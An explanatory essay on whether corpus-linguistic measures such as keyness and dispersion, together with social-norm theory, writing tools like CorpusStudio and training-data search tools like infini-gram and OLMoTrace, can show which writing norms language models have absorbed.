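# Can the methods that find writing norms in text collections show what language models have learned?

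## Corpora, frequencies and norms

Corpus linguistics is the study of language through large collections of text. Corpus linguists count words, grammatical forms and larger structures, and compare the counts across collections to describe how a group of people actually writes or speaks. Teachers and some writing tools use the results to show newcomers how a community writes. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, which learn from far more text than any linguist could read and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

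Suppose a student reads fifty papers in a new field and notices that forty-five of them open the introduction by saying how much attention the topic has received. She will probably open hers the same way, though nobody has told her to. She has inferred a norm from a frequency. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model to find out how it tends to behave, could try the same thing by counting patterns in the text the model learned from, or in the text it produces, and inferring the norms it has absorbed. The student can check her guess by asking her supervisor, or by leaving the sentence out and seeing whether a reviewer objects. An auditor may have little besides the count, so it is important to know what a count can establish.

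### The basic measures

A corpus is a set of texts collected so that researchers can count patterns in them. In *Introduction to the special issue*, Schlitz (2010) says the texts should represent a particular variety of language and be searchable by computer. The first requirement is harder to meet. Linguists often define the variety by register, the kind of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation, news or research papers. A chemist who often writes "the samples were heated" in her papers does not talk that way at dinner, so counts from her papers are a poor guide to her conversation.

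Because corpora differ in size, linguists convert raw counts into rates, usually per million words. A word that occurs 60 times in 1.5 million words has a frequency of 40 per million. Linguists also have to decide what to count. *Developing Questions*, a chapter on corpus analysis for writing researchers, gives the example of a search for every word that begins with "underst", which finds "understanding" and "understood" but also the unrelated word "understudy".

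Collocation is the tendency of words to occur near each other, as "commit" and "crime" do. In transcripts of people trying out a piece of software, the words just before "understand" may indicate who understands, and the words just after it may indicate what they understand. Dispersion is how evenly a word or pattern is spread over the texts or authors of a corpus. Keyness is how strongly a word's frequency in the corpus under study differs from its frequency in a reference corpus, a second collection used for comparison. Which words count as keywords depends on the reference corpus. Research papers compared with conversation will yield "hypothesis" and "significant", while chemistry papers compared with other research papers will yield chemistry terms.

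### A keyness example

Suppose a word occurs 40 times in a million words of papers from one field, and 10 times in a million words of papers from other fields. If the field made no difference, the 50 occurrences should split evenly, 25 to each corpus. The most common keyness statistic, the log-likelihood or G², measures how far the observed counts depart from the expected ones:

G² = 2 × (40 ln(40/25) + 10 ln(10/25)) ≈ 19.3

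Here ln is the natural logarithm. When the corpora differ in size, the expected counts split the total in proportion to corpus size. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a page from Lancaster University's corpus research centre, lists values above 15.13 as significant at p < 0.0001. If the word were equally common in both kinds of writing and its occurrences fell independently, a value this high would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand comparisons.

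That describes the strength of the evidence for a difference, but not the size of the difference. A very common word with 10,630 occurrences in one of these corpora and 10,000 in the other has a G² of about 19.2, practically the same as the word with 40 and 10 occurrences, yet it is only 6 percent more frequent in the first corpus. CASS's *Log Ratio*, which introduces a measure of size, criticizes keyword lists sorted by log-likelihood because the words at the top have the most evidence behind them, even where the actual difference is small. The simplest remedy is to report the ratio of the two frequencies as well. For the word with 40 and 10 occurrences, the ratio is 4 and the Log Ratio, its base-2 logarithm, is 2.

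Now suppose that one author wrote all 40, in a single paper. G² is still 19.3 and the ratio is still 4, because neither depends on where in the corpus the occurrences fall. Both figures now reflect one person's liking for the word rather than a preference shared across the field. Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, object that the usual calculation treats a corpus as one homogeneous whole, and they propose to compute keyness from the number of texts that contain a word. Say each corpus consists of 200 papers of 5,000 words, and the 10 occurrences in the reference corpus fall in ten different papers. The comparison is then 1 paper against 10. The same formula gives a G² of about 8.5, but the word is now characteristic of the other fields.

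In *Not just frequency*, Gries (2025) ranked the words in the "learned" section of the Brown corpus, a million-word sample of American English, by log-likelihood against the rest of the corpus. The top fifty included "staining" and "bronchial", which occur 37 and 29 times in the whole corpus, each in a single file. When Gries ranked the words by dispersion instead, the list included "results", "may", "relatively" and "however", which a scholar in any discipline might need.

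Gries would keep frequency, association with the corpus and dispersion as separate numbers. For dispersion he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in text i, and qᵢ is that text's share of the corpus. A perfectly even spread gives 0. In a corpus of 200 papers of equal length, a word that occurs forty times, all in one paper, gets a value of log₂ 200, about 7.6. If it occurs once in each of forty papers, the value is log₂ 5, about 2.3, the lowest possible for forty occurrences.

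Even that figure can mislead. If one author wrote all forty papers, the word looks well dispersed across texts but is still one person's habit. Finding out what a community does therefore requires counting authors.

### Habits, descriptive norms and injunctive norms

A pattern may be frequent, key and evenly dispersed without being a norm in any interesting sense. *Developing Questions* separates questions that a researcher can answer by observation, such as how often and how evenly a word occurs, from questions that require inference, and it puts questions about convention in the second group. Social scientists use "norm" in several senses, and what the researcher would have to infer depends on which one is meant.

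Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew the standard distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide. The psychologists tested the distinction on littering, partly because it is easy to observe and is governed by a widely held injunctive norm. In their first experiment, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windshield wiper, with no trash can in sight. The experimenters had either cleaned the garage floor or strewn it with litter. Visitors dropped the handbill 11 percent of the time on the clean floor and 41 percent of the time on the littered one. When an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill,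 the figures were 6 percent on the clean floor and 54 percent on the littered one. The experiment varied the evidence of what other people had done, while disapproval of littering remained widespread in American society.

The evidence for the theory's finer predictions is weaker. Cialdini and colleagues expected a single piece of litter on a clean path to reduce littering by making the cleanliness conspicuous. In a second experiment the littering rate fell from 18 to 10 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to litter. The theory's basic distinction does not depend on whether a single piece of litter reduces littering.

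Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, adds a category that matters when counting behaviour. In a collective habit, each person has an independent reason to act and would carry on if everyone else stopped. People in Pittsburgh, for example, wear coats in winter and expect one another to do so, and a person without a coat would cause some puzzlement, but nobody puts on a coat because others do. Bicchieri calls a rule a descriptive norm only if people prefer to follow it on condition that enough others do, as with a fashion. A social norm also requires them to believe that enough others think one ought to follow the rule. For some people that belief is sufficient, while others conform only if they also think they may be punished or rewarded. A social norm in this sense is close to an injunctive norm, but it also includes the expectation that others comply.

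Bicchieri defines a descriptive norm more narrowly than Cialdini and colleagues, for whom it is enough that most people do the thing. An auditor can detect only the broader kind, because counting behavior doesn't show why people behave as they do. In Bicchieri's example, dressing down on Fridays at one firm is a fashion that anyone may ignore, while a dress code in a Los Angeles gang may signal loyalty, and members punish those who break it. Photographs of the two groups could still yield the same statistics.

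A practice can also be common even when many people disapprove of it. Bicchieri describes a society in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread. An observer who counted transactions would conclude, correctly in one sense, that paying the official is the thing to do, but would miss that many of the people paying condemn it.

A practice can be rare in published papers and still be required, as happened in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with text and speech. Few papers in the field had a section headed "Limitations" until the leading conferences made it compulsory, beginning with EMNLP in late 2022. For *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 such sections from papers at two conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2020 and 2025. Only 95 of the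 15,944 papers accepted after the change lacked the section. By subtraction, between 220 and 260 of the collected sections came from the five conferences before the change, while EMNLP 2022 alone accepted 1,376 papers. When the rule took effect, a count of published papers would therefore have found that the section was rare, even though authors now had to include it. A language model trained only on text from before the rule would have learned to leave the section out. ACL Rolling Review, the field's shared reviewing service, now rejects without review any submission that omits it.

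Prohibitions are even harder to find in a corpus. If people obey a prohibition, the forbidden behavior does not occur, and Bicchieri points out that its absence may be due to the prohibition or to something else. For example, research papers contain hardly any insults and hardly any recipes. Only the insults would offend anyone, but their frequencies don't show this difference because both are close to zero.

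### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage can leave its own patterns. In base training, a neural network receives an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to make predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of similar texts. Given the first lines of a fraudulent email, for example, it will tend to write the rest. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable answers, so that the model answers a question instead of, for example, adding more questions. In preference training, human raters or other AI models compare several answers to the same request, and the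 procedure adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they chose more likely. A turn of phrase in a chatbot's writing might therefore come from the web, the people who wrote the sample answers, or the raters' preferences.

An auditor can examine a model's training text, its output, or its internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers the network computes while it processes text. Corpus methods apply most directly to the training text, but developers seldom release all of it. Output is easy to collect in any quantity, but a million answers from one model are like a million pages by one author. A pattern spread evenly across them is evidence only of a steady habit in that model. Companies that sell access to their models typically do not share the internal representations, so work on these relies mostly on models whose weights are public.

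### From a pattern in text to a standard

To conclude that a model has absorbed a norm from text, an auditor has to establish three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The text shows a pattern.
2. The model learned the pattern.
3. The model treats the pattern as a standard.

Corpus measures can establish whether a pattern is characteristic of a set of texts, provided the auditor uses a suitable reference corpus and checks how evenly the pattern is spread, but they do not establish whether a model learned it. Developers filter and repeat parts of their data, later training can weaken or overwrite what the base model learned, and a model may produce the pattern for reasons unrelated to the texts in which the auditor found it. To show that the model learned the pattern from those texts, the auditor needs evidence from the model itself, ideally a comparison between models that differ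 in whether they were trained on those texts.

The claim about a standard concerns normative force, which makes departing from a pattern wrong and not just unusual. A model trained on enough examples of the misspelling "definately" can predict it in a teenager's forum post and still correct it in an essay, because it has learned both spellings but treats only one as correct. Low probability is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a usage as wrong. How the model handles the usage when it edits, grades or gives advice would be better evidence.

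What a language model predicts people will do can differ widely from what it says is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) covers six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. For each situation, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model would. The models predicted that people report about half the time, and less often when the culprit is a friend or relative. But they called reporting right in more than 90 percent of cases, and said they would report at a similar rate. A count of the models' predictions about people would therefore have given a poor estimate of what the models endorse.

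The experiment is a limited test of normative force. The researchers had no data on how often real witnesses report such crimes, so the predictions about people may be wrong. People also often write "yes, it is right to report", so a model could have learned only the descriptive fact that they give this answer, without treating it as a standard that anyone should meet. The models' stated choices followed their moral verdicts, which counts against this reading, but a stated choice is still only an answer to a question. The researchers also compared differently trained versions of OLMo, a family of openly released models, and found that the gap between "should" and "would" varied with the later training and with model size. Some of the standard may therefore have come from the people and procedures that shaped the model after it was trained on its corpus.

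## CorpusStudio: showing writers what earlier papers do

A student who reads fifty papers to learn how her field opens an introduction is doing corpus analysis by hand. *CorpusStudio* (Dang, Buschek and colleagues, 2025) describes a text editor that does the searching and sorting for her. As she drafts, it shows her which sections earlier authors included, in what order, and how they worded sentences like the one she is writing. All the examples come from published papers, and the tool writes nothing itself. Dang and colleagues wanted writers to learn a community's unwritten conventions from many examples at once, and to see where authors differ.

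CorpusStudio's corpus consists of 478 papers published between 2021 and 2023 at IUI and UIST, two conferences in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Papers at these conferences typically present a system that the authors built.

### Grouping section titles

A sidebar lists the section titles of earlier papers in roughly the order they occur. In a sample of 128 papers, "Introduction" comes first and "Related Work" follows it in about 80 percent. Two papers have a section titled "An Interactive Walkthrough". A bar beside each group of titles shows the group's size, and a click opens the group to show variants such as "Implementation Details" under "Implementation".

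The grouping method is Positional Diction Clustering. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, invented it to compare the sentences in many answers from language models. Dang and colleagues apply it to section titles, as follows:

1. For every pair of titles, the program counts the words they share, relative to their combined length. "Implementation" and "Implementation Details" share one word and have three between them.
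2. Each title starts in a group of its own. The program goes through the pairs from most to least similar, and merges two groups if the titles are similar enough and occur at a similar point in their papers. At least 70 percent of the titles in the merged group must come from different papers, which stops one paper with several similar titles from forming a group by itself.
3. The program orders the groups by the average position of their titles. A title without a counterpart stays in a group of one.

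Position matters because a "User Study" near the start of a paper probably has a different purpose from one near the end. The program also keeps groups with only one member, so a writer can see departures from the usual outline as well as the outline itself.

### One writer's query

P3, a participant in the study, was looking for a way to introduce her formative study, the research designers do to learn what people need before they build a system. She placed the cursor in her draft and pressed Tab. CorpusStudio combined the paragraph at the cursor with its section title and computed an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It had already computed an embedding for every sentence in the corpus, each combined with its own section title. Because the embeddings include section titles, a search from a section on participants is more likely to return sentences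 from other sections on participants.

P3 then saw the 25 sentences whose embeddings were closest to that of her own text, each beside the sentence that followed it in its paper. Dang and colleagues had also tried showing 10 and 50. They wanted enough examples to reveal a pattern and keep writers from copying any single one, but not enough to overwhelm them. By default, the tool gives each of the twenty most frequent words in the results its own colour, ignoring words like "the", so that shared phrasing stands out.

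Hovering over a result shows its context. P3 noticed that other authors introduced the study's design and steps before describing the procedure in detail. She considered dividing her own section into subsections and making the transition less abrupt. She could bookmark the sentences and add notes but not paste them into her draft, because Dang and colleagues had disabled copying to discourage plagiarism.

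The sidebar shows how many papers have a given section, but the 25 sentences don't show how common a phrasing is, because the search picks them for their resemblance to the draft. If twenty of them begin with "We conducted", it doesn't follow that 80 percent of papers use that phrasing. A writer with an unusual turn of phrase may find the few authors who share it. Participants said they felt more confident when they saw that others had written in a similar way, but a search for similar sentences will tend to find such examples whether or not the phrasing is typical.

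### What sixteen writers reported

Dang and colleagues recruited 16 people, from undergraduates to faculty members, nearly all of them working on an HCI manuscript. Each participant outlined half of a paper in Google Docs, using their usual resources, and the other half in CorpusStudio, with the section titles beside the page. The order of the two tools varied. Participants had up to five minutes for each half, then spent twenty minutes writing prose with all of CorpusStudio's features.

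Participants rated the tool as more useful for outlining than a blank document (p = 0.003), but the survey questions differed slightly. One asked how useful it was to write in the document, and the other asked how useful the section-title feature was. The result is also unsurprising, since a list of relevant titles is likely to be more useful than an empty page.

The results on norms were weaker. Participants did not find it significantly easier with CorpusStudio to match their target venue's style, create the structure it expects, or spot when other authors had broken its norms. CorpusStudio also made no significant difference to how well they said they understood the venue's expectations or could tell when to break them. Participants also compared the section titles with their experience of reading earlier papers.

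Their other answers were more favourable. Fourteen of the 16 said that the section titles made outlining easier, although nine found CorpusStudio more overwhelming than the blank document. After the prose task, all but two said that reading many sentences had helped them better understand what the venue expects. Eight said they had a clearer sense of when to break those expectations, four disagreed and four were neutral. The prose task had no comparison condition, so these answers don't show whether reading papers for an hour would have helped as much. Dang and colleagues also didn't ask reviewers or experienced authors to judge the drafts.

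There is also a problem with the statistics. Every participant used both tools (a within-subjects design), but Dang and colleagues analysed the ratings with the Mann-Whitney U test, which assumes two independent groups and ignores which ratings came from the same person. Suppose twelve writers rate a blank page, two at each point from 1 to 6, and all rate the tool one point higher. If each writer were equally likely to prefer either option, all twelve would prefer the same one only about once in two thousand times. But the Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.2, because the two sets of ratings overlap heavily.

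The error therefore matters most for the null results. If people who rated one tool highly also tended to rate the other highly, the test could have missed real differences in how well participants thought they could identify norms, and the p-value of 0.003 for usefulness is, if anything, too high. If the people who most disliked the blank page most liked the tool, the p-values would instead be too low. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would have accounted for how each person's two ratings were related.

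### When a search finds nothing

When their searches found little that resembled their topic, some participants inferred that the topic was new. The corpus could not support that conclusion because it covered only two conferences over three years, as Dang and colleagues had told everyone at the start. P4 was "pretty happy" that her kind of work might not yet be present in the two communities, "or in the HCI community in general", and took this as a sign that she was on the right track. P9 saw an opportunity to contribute something novel.

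If one HCI paper in 160 discusses a topic, even a random sample of 478 papers has about a 5 percent chance of missing it, since (1 − 1/160)⁴⁷⁸ ≈ 0.05. The corpus leaves out every other conference and journal in the field, so it is not a random sample of HCI. The search can also miss a relevant paper that uses different words. It always returns the 25 closest sentences, however distant they are, so a participant who "found nothing" had judged that none of those 25 was close enough. Some participants reworded their drafts to get different results.

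The absence of something from a corpus is informative only if the corpus would probably have included it had it existed, and if the search would probably have found it. Even then, the reason for its absence is still unknown.

An omission from the writer's own draft is easier to interpret. The retrieved sentences reminded P13 to mention how much a study's participants were paid, and P15 noticed a step that other authors reported and that P15 had carried out but not mentioned. In both cases, the corpus contained examples of the missing detail, and the writer knew the facts about the study.

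### Counting what sentences do

CorpusStudio finds similar sentences but leaves the writer to work out their purpose. In 1981 the linguist John Swales instead divided text by purpose. He examined 48 introductions to research articles and described them as a sequence of "moves", passages that each do a particular job. *Utilizing the Literatures in Teaching the Research Paper* (Swales, 1987) sets out four moves under the heading "creating a research space". The writer claims that the area is important, summarizes earlier research, shows that this research is incomplete, and presents the new work as filling the gap.

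Swales illustrates this with a paper on exam marking. The paper first says that a second examiner re-marks a script in "many situations", which establishes that the topic matters. It then reports earlier suggestions that the second examiner's judgment suffers if the first examiner's marks are visible, worded so that the evidence sounds tentative. It proposes that examiners cannot help being influenced, and finally announces an experiment that compares scripts with and without the earlier marks.

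The same move can take many forms. "Little attention has been paid to", "it is not yet clear whether" and "previous studies are limited to" all point to a gap, but they share almost no words, so a list of keywords would not group them. To count them together, someone has to decide that they serve the same purpose.

In *Quantitative metrics to the CARS model in academic discourse in biology introductions*, Lam and Nnamoko (2024) counted moves in the introductions of 50 biology papers. They used a later version of Swales's model, which has three moves instead of four. One researcher labelled all 1,297 sentences. Reviewing earlier research was the only step that appeared in every introduction. In about half of the 139 instances where writers made room for their own work, they pointed to a gap. In the others, they used methods such as disputing an earlier claim or raising a question. Reviews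 of earlier research also repeatedly appeared in the middle of other moves, so the real introductions were less orderly than the model.

They also differ between fields. In *Genre analysis of article introductions in economics*, Lakic found that eight of 80 introductions lacked the opening move. Swales himself describes such models as caricatures that simplify a text to capture its general identity, not as templates every text must fit.

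Swales also gives an example in which explicit advice and common practice differ. Most of the writing manuals that discussed the question told scientists to state their main findings in the introduction, though one told them not to. Swales had his students check the advice against papers in their own disciplines, and in his experience authors mostly ignored the advice. A count of papers would show the practice but not the advice, or which of the two a given editor would enforce.

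DocuScope, software from Carnegie Mellon University, automates this kind of labelling. According to the university's *DocuScope*, the project began in 1998 and is built around a dictionary of tens of millions of English phrases that David Kaufer, a professor of English, classified by their effect on readers. The surrounding words can reverse a phrase's effect. *History and background*, an introduction to the software, contrasts "they know what they're doing", which expresses confidence, with "they doubt they know what they're doing", which expresses uncertainty. The program often lets a longer phrase override a shorter one inside it.

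In *Making the Invisible Visible in Writing Classrooms*, Werner and Ishizaki (2017) used DocuScope on student papers. One of its categories, "Swales Gaps", was among the most frequent in research proposals but not in cover letters. Other categories distinguish citations that endorse a source ("X has shown"), cast doubt on it ("X purports") or do neither ("X states"). Each student received a marked-up copy of their paper and a chart comparing it with their classmates' papers. Some were surprised to find that they had relied on one type of citation without thinking about it.

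The chart includes the class median, which describes what learners in one classroom did. Werner and Ishizaki say that students should not aim for it. They want a student who is far from the median to explain why, and the student may have a good reason.

A later version, DocuScope Write & Audit, lets students check a draft before they submit it. For a version aimed at statistics students, a dissertation project at Carnegie Mellon University analysed more than 1,200 texts, both published research and student work. CAUSE, an organization for statistics education, says the program tags a draft according to predefined expectations for the type of assignment. These expectations are closer to a standard than a class median is, but the people who derived them from the counts set that standard.

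### When frequency can stand in for a norm

A newcomer who adopts a section title because CorpusStudio shows that it is common is treating frequency as a norm. This is often reasonable, because the papers have passed peer review, they are written in the same register and for the same audience as hers, and she can judge each pattern before using it. These conditions hold more fully in some cases than in others.

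Dang and colleagues argue that the examples can be assumed to meet the community's quality standards because they passed peer review. Reviewers do care about writing. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (2025) lists "well written" and requests to rewrite a line as recurring phrases in reviews. But reviewers accept or reject a whole paper, mostly for reasons other than the writing.

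The best evidence comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. A paper's overall rating was most closely related to its contribution score, then to its soundness score. Papers accepted as posters also averaged higher for presentation than rejected papers (2.87 out of 4, against 2.55), and reviewers of low-rated papers often complained of unclear wording. Some of this gap may arise because reviewers who like a paper's idea are generous about everything else. A presentation score also covers the whole paper, so it does not show that reviewers approved of any particular phrase.

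The writing style associated with acceptance can also change quickly. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Before ChatGPT's release, acceptance was weakly correlated with easier prose and slightly longer sentences. In 2024 and 2025, it was instead correlated with harder prose and shorter sentences, and the correlation was stronger. These are correlations from one conference, but they suggest that a corpus ending in 2023 may already be a poor guide to what reviewers prefer.

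Finding out whether reviewers select for a phrase requires comparing accepted papers with rejected ones. If 60 percent of both groups open their implementation section with "We implemented", reviewers have not selected for the phrase. This comparison is possible with ICLR's archive but not with CorpusStudio's corpus, which contains no rejected papers.

Many conventions are in place before reviewers see a paper. The biology papers that Lam and Nnamoko studied were preprints, which authors can post without waiting for peer review, and they already contained Swales's moves. Their authors may have been anticipating reviewers, or writing like the papers they had read. Lam and Nnamoko note that little research has examined what peer review and editing add to the rhetorical quality of articles.

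Drafts can provide evidence that published papers lack. Swales recounts a study by the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who followed a paper on recovering protein from potatoes through its revisions. The first draft described the work as a search for an alternative method that would give a more acceptable product. After comments from colleagues, including the institute's director, the final version described it only as a comparison of three methods, dropped several "dangerous" claims and hedged more. The published paper contains the cautious wording, but only the drafts and comments show that colleagues had pushed for it. Acceptance by itself shows only that reviewers did not think a paper's phrasing bad enough to reject it.

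The second condition, a shared register and audience, held only partly in the study. Eleven participants were writing for CHI, an HCI conference outside the corpus, and only two were definitely writing for a conference in it. Most participants were generalizing from related conferences when they rated how well they understood their target venue's norms. That probably works for a section on participants, which looks much the same across HCI, but less well for terminology. P1 pointed out that venues define even "LLMs" differently. The type of paper also matters. P7 set aside the common titles about implementation because the contribution of P7's paper lay elsewhere.

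Even within the right venue, counting how many papers do something doesn't show how many authors do it. However, a writer doesn't need a reference corpus, because she wants to know what papers at her conference contain, whether or not other fields do the same. "Related Work" would be a poor keyword for HCI because it is common in many fields, but she would still want to know that papers at her conference include it.

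Human judgment can correct for some of these problems. Participants rejected common titles when they disliked the wording, and some deliberately looked for rare ones. But P10 was less drawn to titles that appeared in only one or two papers, because P10 couldn't be sure they were common practice. That is a sensible rule for a writer who wants to be inconspicuous, though a rare title may be perfectly acceptable. Judgment can also be wrong, as it was when participants mistook failed searches for novelty.

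The people the tool is meant to help also have the weakest judgment. Most participants had already written at least three papers, and three were faculty members, so they knew community standards that a first-time author would not. A beginner can ask someone more experienced. P6 wanted to share annotated sentences with students, which would add an experienced author's opinion to the examples. A language model in base training gets no such opinion on each pattern. It would learn from the same frequencies, mixed with web text that no reviewer has filtered.

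## Searching the training text: what it contains and what it leaves out

When a developer releases a model's training text, anyone can look up which phrases appeared in training and how often. But the text is so large that even counting a phrase takes special software. The Brown corpus has a million words, while the training data of one OLMo model runs to 4.6 trillion tokens. Besides the count, an auditor needs to know how the developer used the text and what its writers left unsaid.

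### Counting a phrase in a trillion words

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This avoids reading the whole corpus for every query, which would be far too slow, and storing a table of phrase counts, which would be impractically large. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of every five-token phrase would fill 28 terabytes, and longer phrases would need far more.

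Take a corpus of six words, "to be or not to be". Sorting its six positions alphabetically gives this list:

| Place in the list | Position in the corpus | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the middle column (6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1). Because the list is sorted, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are the fifth and sixth, so the phrase occurs twice. The program finds each of these entries by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. A list of 1.4 trillion entries takes only about forty halvings.

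Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora totaling about 5 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase appears in the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The index for that corpus is 10 terabytes and took two days to build.

Counts also show how often a word w follows a given context c:

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

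In the six-word corpus, "be" occurs twice and "or" follows it once, so the probability is 1/2. Liu and colleagues used this formula to predict the next token of human-written documents, taking as context the longest stretch of preceding text that occurred in their corpus. The method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, even though they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. When they limited the phrases to five tokens, the figure fell to 29 percent. Much ordinary writing therefore repeats earlier wording, and exact counts capture this repetition.

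Phrase searches miss writing habits that can be worded in many ways, such as Swales's rhetorical moves. The search engine can look for documents that contain any of several phrases, but someone has to think of the phrases first.

### Tracing an answer to its possible sources

An auditor can also start from something the model wrote and look for the same words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo models, using the infini-gram index. It works in five steps:

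1. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. This takes a single lookup. Suppose the answer contains "to be happy" and the training data is the six-word corpus above. In the sorted list, "to be happy" would fall between the fifth and sixth entries. Both of these begin with "to be", so the longest match is two words. The program discards runs that continue past the end of a sentence and runs that lie inside longer ones.
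2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keeps the runs with the lowest products. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, keeps at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the user's prompt and the model's answer.

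The first three steps take about four and a half seconds. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of hobbit fan fiction. It also found a line of arithmetic in a competition problem word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

Such a match is evidence that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the document caused the output. The model may have learned "I'm going on an adventure" from other documents, or put the words together on its own. To find out whether the document made a difference, someone would have to retrain the model without it.

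The second step also makes the tool less useful for finding norms. Suppose that each word of a five-word phrase makes up 1 percent of all text. The product of the five frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰. A two-word phrase whose words each occur once in a million words has a product of 10⁻¹², so it ranks ahead. This ranking suits someone tracing the source of a striking expression, but the tool will often drop stock phrases because they tend to consist of common words. Stock phrases are the most likely to carry a writing convention, so an auditor looking for conventions has to use plain counts instead.

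Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code in which the researchers renamed the variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it trailed by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. Paraphrasing would presumably break up matches in prose the same way.

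### What audits of web text found

The first large audits looked at where web text came from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned copy of English web pages from April 2019 that Google had used to train its T5 models. C4 contains 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Google's patent search site contributed the most text. Perhaps a tenth or slightly more of the patents came from offices that require another language, so much of the English in those patents was probably machine-translated. Some older patents had also been converted from scanned pages by software that introduces spelling errors.

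Just over half of the pages were on servers in the United States. For every thousand American pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, because many sites rent space abroad. Still, C4 is a poor source for finding out how Nigerians write to their elders.

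The makers of C4 also deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. This removed about 8 percent of the documents and 21 percent of the tokens that had survived the other filters. The share of tokens was probably higher because long pages have more chances to include a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine or law. The filter removed 42 percent of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English, compared with 6 percent of those it identified as white-aligned English. The exact rates are uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets, not web pages, but the difference is large.

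An auditor who searched C4 for a word on the developers' blocklist would find no uses of it, because the developers removed pages containing listed words. The auditor could not tell from this result whether people on the web avoid the word.

Dodge and colleagues largely had to decide for themselves what to look for, but language models can now do part of that work. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) connected a model to a corpus search engine and asked it to investigate words such as "very" and "really". The model proposed hypotheses, ran queries and revised the hypotheses that the counts did not support. On a second corpus, it closely reproduced the figures of two published studies. Without the corpus, the same model could describe general trends but could not support them with counts. Yu and colleagues also logged every query, so a reader can check whether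 the model found a pattern in the corpus or recalled it from training.

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used a similar agent to look for faults in a training corpus. They chose the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection that covers more than a thousand languages and applies one cleaning recipe to all of them. The Slovak part has 26.5 million documents from 2013 to 2024. The agent could count anything in the documents' metadata for free but could read at most 300 documents per run. For each fault it had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample of these without knowing why they had been chosen, and marked a document as defective if it was not Slovak or was junk. Three runs, at less than three dollars each, produced seven findings:

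| What the rules picked out | Share of all documents | Share of the sample judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosting (one rule) | 5.32% | 74% |
| Adult spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.20% to 0.39% | 83% to 100% |
| Czech, or Czech mixed with Slovak (two rules) | 0.12% and 0.17% | 53% and 81% |
| Machine-translated articles, mostly on health (one rule) | 0.28% | 7% |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 8% |

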